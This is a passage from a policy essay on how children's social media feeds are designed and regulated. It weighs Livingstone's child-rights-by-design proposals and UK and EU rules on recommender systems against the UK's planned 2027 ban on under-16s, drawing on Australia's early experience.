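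It takes some care to separate Livingstone's position from that of 5Rights, because the charity published the 2021 report and both of her co-authors worked on its projects. The report attributes the call for enforceable regulation, international agreements and impact assessments during design to 5Rights itself. Livingstone and her co-authors were less certain in 2021 about how much regulation would be necessary. They wrote that nobody knew whether the market or public demand could provide enough incentive.

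Livingstone and Pothong returned to the question in *Child rights impact assessment* (2025), a *Policy & Internet* article based on desk research, interviews with designers and developers, and a review of companies' practice. They found many barriers to using these assessments and only partial use of them. Good practice was most evident where companies were responding to data protection rules, and among telecommunications companies after campaigning by UNICEF and others. This suggests that outside pressure matters a good deal, although companies under pressure may also publish the most about what they do.

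UNICEF has since tried to make assessments easier. Its *Assessing child rights impacts in relation to the digital environment* offers companies a toolbox, including a spreadsheet with steps to fill in and automatic outputs. A small company could find this very useful, but a standard form also makes it easier to complete an assessment without much thought.

### Do developers use the guidance?

In *Embedding children's rights in the digital environment*, Livingstone and Pothong hoped that design schools would teach Child Rights by Design, regulators would promote it and investors would value it. But most of the developers Pothong and Livingstone (2025) interviewed for *Global developers' insights into Child Rights by Design* were unfamiliar with children's rights and with the resources available to guide them. They interviewed 36 developers and seven academics or child rights experts.

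This is weaker evidence about the guidance than it seems, because the researchers held 19 of the interviews, in Europe and North America, to help them write it. Those participants could hardly have been using it yet. The other 24 interviews came later and covered other regions, including Asia, Africa and Latin America. The researchers found participants through their professional networks and LinkedIn, which probably favoured people with some interest in the subject, so awareness among developers generally may be even lower.

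The report describes products that fit many of the principles, such as HackShield, a free Dutch game that teaches children about online security. But Pothong and Livingstone judged the fit themselves, so it does not show that the game's makers followed the guidance.

The interviews are more informative about the obstacles to designing for children's rights. Developers described investors and clients who had other priorities, and most said that such design took extra time and money. The head of a German social media start-up planned to moderate content and verify ages manually until the company had 500,000 users, because it couldn't afford automated services. A product manager in Indonesia struggled to find time for features that the client's leadership had not prioritised.

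Most of those who complained about cost worked for small or medium-sized organisations. Their difficulties do not explain the choices of companies like Meta or TikTok, which have far more money. Losing viewing time is likely to be the greater obstacle for a large platform.

Pothong and Livingstone recommend making children's rights an overarching objective, training developers, building a business case and improving regulation. One of their interviewees, the co-founder of a design company working in Israel and the United States, thought that only a minority of designers read guidelines because they want to make a difference. The co-founder said that the leading companies usually have other interests and "will go by regulations".

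## What should the law require, and would an age ban do the job?

If leading companies follow regulations rather than guidelines, Livingstone's proposals depend heavily on what the law says about feeds. The UK and the EU regulate children's feeds, and some of their rules come close to what she asks for. But the UK also plans to keep under-16s off most social media from May 2027, and Livingstone has warned against that kind of policy.

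### What the law asks of a feed

The oldest of the UK rules is the Age Appropriate Design Code, which took effect in 2021. It was issued under data protection law by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces that law. Under the code's standard on profiling, quoted in *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024), companies should keep features that rely on profiling "switched off by default (unless there is a compelling reason to do otherwise)". A feed that ranks videos by what a child has watched relies on profiling, so the standard is very close to Livingstone and Pothong's advice. Yet teenagers on the big platforms still get personalised feeds. The exception leaves room for this because a company can argue that users came for the personalisation.

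The Online Safety Act 2023 deals with harm more directly. Services that children are likely to use must assess the risks to them, including risks from recommender systems, and reduce those risks. The Act puts pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in a group that children should not encounter at all. For a second group, which includes bullying and violent content, services must provide protection suited to the child's age. Ofcom's codes of practice, in force since July 2025, apply these groups to feeds. A service with a medium or high risk should keep the first group out of children's recommendations and make the second less prominent. Large services should also let children indicate what they don't want in their feeds.

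These rules should catch much of what the avatar tests found. They are weaker on the spirals that young people described in interviews, because many of the videos involved would be hard to place in either group. Wood points out that some content, for example about body image, may be harmless on its own but harmful when a child sees it many times in quick succession.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which took full effect in 2024, covers how feeds work in more detail. Platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that does not use profiling, and must assess and reduce the "systemic" risks from their services, including risks to children's rights. Article 28 requires a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors and bans advertising to them based on profiling.

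In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to apply Article 28. They advise platforms to give more weight to what children say they want than to how they behave, to keep children from getting stuck in one kind of content, and to turn autoplay off by default. A feed that followed this advice would be less likely to treat an angry comment as a sign of interest. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform has complied with Article 28.

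| What Livingstone asks for | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling off by default | The design code asks for this, with an exception for compelling reasons | The largest platforms must offer an unprofiled feed but need not make it the default |
| An assessment of all children's rights | The required assessment concentrates on harm | The largest platforms must consider children's rights among other systemic risks |
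| Checks by outsiders | Ofcom is exploring a requirement for independent audits | The largest platforms must undergo yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data |
| A public authority to settle contested cases | Ofcom can enforce the rules but does not approve feeds before launch | The Commission and national regulators can enforce the rules but do not approve feeds before launch |

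The most important gap is probably that profiling is on by default. A child who doesn't know why their videos are changing is unlikely to look for a switch that turns profiling off, so a right to an unprofiled feed mainly helps children who already understand the problem. Wood suggests regulators may need to consider making the unprofiled feed the default.

### What companies have changed

Livingstone's centre, which favours regulation, commissioned Steve Wood to find out whether regulation works. Wood is a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, which issued the code he was judging. But his method is simple and he published his list of changes, so readers can check much of his work.

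He searched the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for changes to children's privacy and safety announced between 2017 and early 2024. He found 128, counting each change separately when a press release announced several. Of these, 63 were protections "by default", which work without anyone switching them on, and 37 were tools that a child or parent has to use. Another 21 gave people information, and seven improved support, such as ways to report a post.

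The companies' announcements mentioned specific legislation only five times, so Wood mostly inferred the law's influence from the timing of the changes. The companies made 42 changes in 2021, more than in any other year, including 25 new defaults. Of those defaults, 21 came in the summer or early autumn, around the time the design code took effect in September. This timing is good evidence that the code led to the changes it specifies, such as private accounts. It is weaker evidence for other changes, and Wood suggests that political scrutiny may explain some of that year's activity.

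Wood gives no total for feeds, but his list includes at least ten changes that clearly concern them. Nine of those ten date from 2022 or 2023, which fits his view that the DSA and the Online Safety Act were the main influences. Five are tools, such as Instagram's chronological feed and TikTok's option to turn personalisation off. YouTube's change is much closer to what Livingstone wants. In November 2023, YouTube announced limits on repeatedly recommending certain topics to teenagers, including videos that idealise particular body weights. The limits affect how often a teenager sees such videos, whether or not the videos break a rule.

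Wood could not verify how well these measures worked. He wrote to 50 companies and eight replied, but none gave a detailed breakdown of the changes it had made in response to each law. The evidence he found on tools is discouraging. In an Ofcom survey of social media and video users aged 16 and over, 26% had used content controls at least once, and only 38% of those said their experience had improved.

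Wood's second study, summarised in 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026), covers 2024 to 2026 and a much wider range of services, including games and AI chatbots. He recorded 108 changes across 70 platforms. Only five platforms answered his requests for information, and several large ones said they lacked the resources. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety and privacy protections* (2026) reports that, at the four companies from the first study, tools such as parental controls had overtaken defaults as the most common kind of change.

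This doesn't mean that the four companies removed their earlier protections. Wood counts new changes, and a company can make teenagers' accounts private by default only once. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, recognises this explanation but thinks the companies are also putting their effort into measures that are easy to announce and hard to verify. The count doesn't show which explanation matters more. It also doesn't show whether feeds became safer, since one major change to ranking could do more for children than a dozen new parental controls.

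Posos Devrani's most useful point is that section 49(1) of the Online Safety Act treats a company that follows Ofcom's codes as having met its safety duty. A company that knows its feed is causing a problem the codes don't cover then has little legal reason to fix it. Wood's second study recommends removing this protection and having Ofcom approve the risk assessments for high-risk features before those features reach children.

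Approval before launch would go further than the child rights impact assessments Livingstone recommended in 2021, which companies would carry out themselves and might treat as a formality. But the law would need to define "high-risk" so that Ofcom didn't have to approve every small adjustment, and companies couldn't substantially change an approved feed without new approval.

### How far regulators have got

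Regulators have begun to press companies about feeds specifically. Techwalla's *Ofcom Says TikTok YouTube Child Safety Measures Fall Short* reports that Ofcom found no meaningful new steps from either company to protect children from harmful recommendations. Both replied that their existing systems were sufficient, while Snapchat, Roblox and Meta agreed to concrete changes. *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026), an article by the Christian charity CARE, reports that Ofcom is also exploring independent audits to verify what platforms tell it. Ofcom may need them, because a regulator that relies on a company's description of its own feed is in much the same position as Wood was.

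In the EU, the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in 2024 over issues including addictive design, harmful content and the protection of minors. By May 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had cited action under the DSA involving TikTok, Meta and X. She also said that a further legal proposal might follow, as Digital Watch's *Meta gives parents deeper insight into teen algorithms* reports. Wood's second study found that enforcement was intensifying in the UK and the EU in 2026, but that there was no evidence so far that it was changing companies' broader strategies.

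### The case for an age limit

This slow progress is one of the best arguments for a ban. A child who was 13 when the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023 is now 16 or 17, and in 2026 Ofcom was still asking two of the largest platforms for safer feeds. The companies also have a financial reason to move slowly. Wood cites an estimate that six platforms earned nearly $11 billion from advertising to American users under 18 in 2022. And it is far easier for a regulator to check whether a 14-year-old can open an account than whether a ranking system is good for them.

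Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, made the best-known case for keeping children off social media until 16 in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He blames the "great rewiring of childhood" for much of the rise in adolescent mental illness since the early 2010s. Many academics reply that he mistakes correlation for causation. But Haidt also argues that families find it hard to act alone, because a teenager who leaves Instagram while their friends stay may lose touch with them. A common age limit would reduce that problem whether or not social media is the main cause of mental illness.

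Livingstone's own interviews also give advocates of a ban some support. If even skilled young people cannot reliably steer a feed, it is reasonable to ask why a 13-year-old should have one at all. In *Social media ban doesn't curb free speech*, Ivanov (2026) welcomes the prospect of children no longer scrolling for hours through content chosen by algorithms, and argues that the ban should start sooner.

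The British government announced its ban in June 2026, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026) sets out the December regulations. From 26 May 2027, services covered by the ban must use highly effective age checks to keep out under-16s. The government expects these to include TikTok, Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat, X, Facebook, Reddit and several others. Children will still be able to use messaging apps.

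The government defines the ban's scope largely by how a service is designed. A service where people view other users' content will be covered if it has an infinite feed, or if it combines prominent interaction between users with persuasive features such as visible likes or a recommender algorithm. This makes the ban more like a design rule than it first appears. In principle, a company could stay outside it by building a version for 14-year-olds with a feed that ends and no persuasive features. It is unclear whether any large company would find that worth doing.

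### Livingstone's case against rushing

After the House of Lords voted for a policy like Australia's, Livingstone set out her objections in *The UK shouldn't rush to a social media ban* (23 January 2026). She argues that such a bold step needs caution and more evidence, and that the children affected should have a voice.

The government has since acted on both. It held a national consultation from March to May, and Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online* mentions a pilot of bans, curfews and app time limits in the homes of 300 teenagers. The department's *Fact sheet* (2026) says nine in ten parents in the consultation backed a ban for under-16s. Two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should not be allowed on at least some platforms.

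A survey by Staksrud, Livingstone and Ólafsson found less enthusiasm for age bans. For EU Kids Online's *European children's use, views and worries on age bans on social media*, they analysed answers from 29,169 children aged 9 to 16 in 19 European countries, collected between April 2025 and April 2026. When asked whether age restrictions would make them feel safer online, 33% said yes and 45% disagreed. Some 47% felt that a ban would take away their own responsibility to decide.

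LSE's *Social media bans risk excluding children from important opportunities* (2026) also says that a "majority" of children thought a ban would limit their freedom and rights. But its own figures add up to 45%, with 26% strongly agreeing and 19% somewhat agreeing, so it is better to describe the children as divided.

The British consultation and the European survey don't necessarily conflict, because their questions were different. A 15-year-old could easily think that some platforms are unsuitable for younger children without expecting a ban to make them feel safer. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so the British percentages may not represent the whole country. Children's dislike of a restriction doesn't show that it would fail to protect them, but it does make them more likely to try to get round it.

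The survey also shows how many children an effective ban would affect. In the six countries with data on social media profiles, 34% of children aged 9 to 11 had one, rising to 70% at 12 to 14 and 89% at 15 to 16. Up to one in five children across Europe had encountered some forms of problematic content posted by other users, most often conspiracy theories. Only 48% said they felt safe online. Children from poorer homes were more likely to search online for information about mental health, so losing access to some sources could hurt them more.

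Staksrud, Livingstone and Ólafsson state that their findings do not establish whether social media causes harm. The findings also can't show whether vulnerable children seek out upsetting content or simply meet more of it. The exposure figures therefore can't prove that a ban is necessary or that it would be useless. The three researchers accept that an effective ban might reduce some risks for some younger children, but say it would also take away important opportunities. They prefer safer design along the lines of the Commission's Article 28 guidelines. Livingstone repeated this view in June, saying that it was time for services to be "designed and regulated in ways that respect all of children's rights".

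Her position would be stronger if design regulation were already working well. Waiting for better evidence also harms the children using today's feeds. But a ban is hard to reverse once companies and families have adapted to it, and the first evidence from elsewhere is very recent.

### Early evidence and enforcement

Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s began in December 2025. eSafety, the online safety regulator, describes the position after three months in its first evaluation, *Early days early insights* (2026). It stresses that platforms need effective age checks, since a child can give a false age, and must deal with attempts to get round the rules. eSafety presents the results as a snapshot and plans further surveys. Three months may be enough to learn whether children still have accounts, but it is too short to learn much about their mental health.

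Experience in Britain gives reasons to doubt that an age ban would work. Ofcom found that 84% of children aged 8 to 12 use at least one of YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, although all five set a minimum age of 13. This is a slightly unfair test of the new law, because platforms have mostly relied on children to give their real age, and some YouTube viewing needs no account. But children get around stricter checks too. Posos Devrani cites research by the charity Internet Matters after Ofcom's codes took effect, in which around a third of children said they had bypassed an age check. More than a quarter of parents had let their child do so.

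A ban that some children get around could still reduce use considerably, especially if enough of a child's friends leave. But the children who remain may be worse off, because a 14-year-old who passes as an adult will probably get an adult's feed, without the filters that Ofcom's codes require for children.

The EU is moving in the same direction, but more slowly. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that most member states are pursuing their own restrictions. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a common age limit of 16, but would let parents give permission from 13. The Commission asked a special panel for advice, and the panel's co-chairs, Fegert and Melchior, reported in July 2026.

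### What happens at 16?

An age ban does not by itself change the feed that children will see once they are old enough to use a service. 5Rights Foundation's *Growing up in the Online World*, its response to the British consultation, makes this argument. The charity wants a legal minimum age of 13, a prohibition on personalised services below that age, and certification of services before they can admit 13- to 18-year-olds. These proposals shouldn't be taken as Livingstone's, though she and the charity both prioritise changing how services are designed over excluding children.

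The British government intends to lay regulations by May 2027 that turn off autoplay and impose overnight curfews by default for 16- and 17-year-olds, who will be able to change both settings. Ofcom's codes will continue to cover this age group. None of this would stop a platform from ranking a 16-year-old's feed by predicted viewing time.

The girl who drifted from baking to diets was 12, and an effective ban would have kept her off TikTok. But most of the 62 people Livingstone interviewed were between 16 and 19, old enough to have accounts under the new law. Starting later might have left some of them in better health at that age, but others might have met the same videos with less experience of how a feed changes. The Australians who lost their accounts at 15 are now reaching 16, so researchers will soon be able to study teenagers who return to these feeds after a gap.
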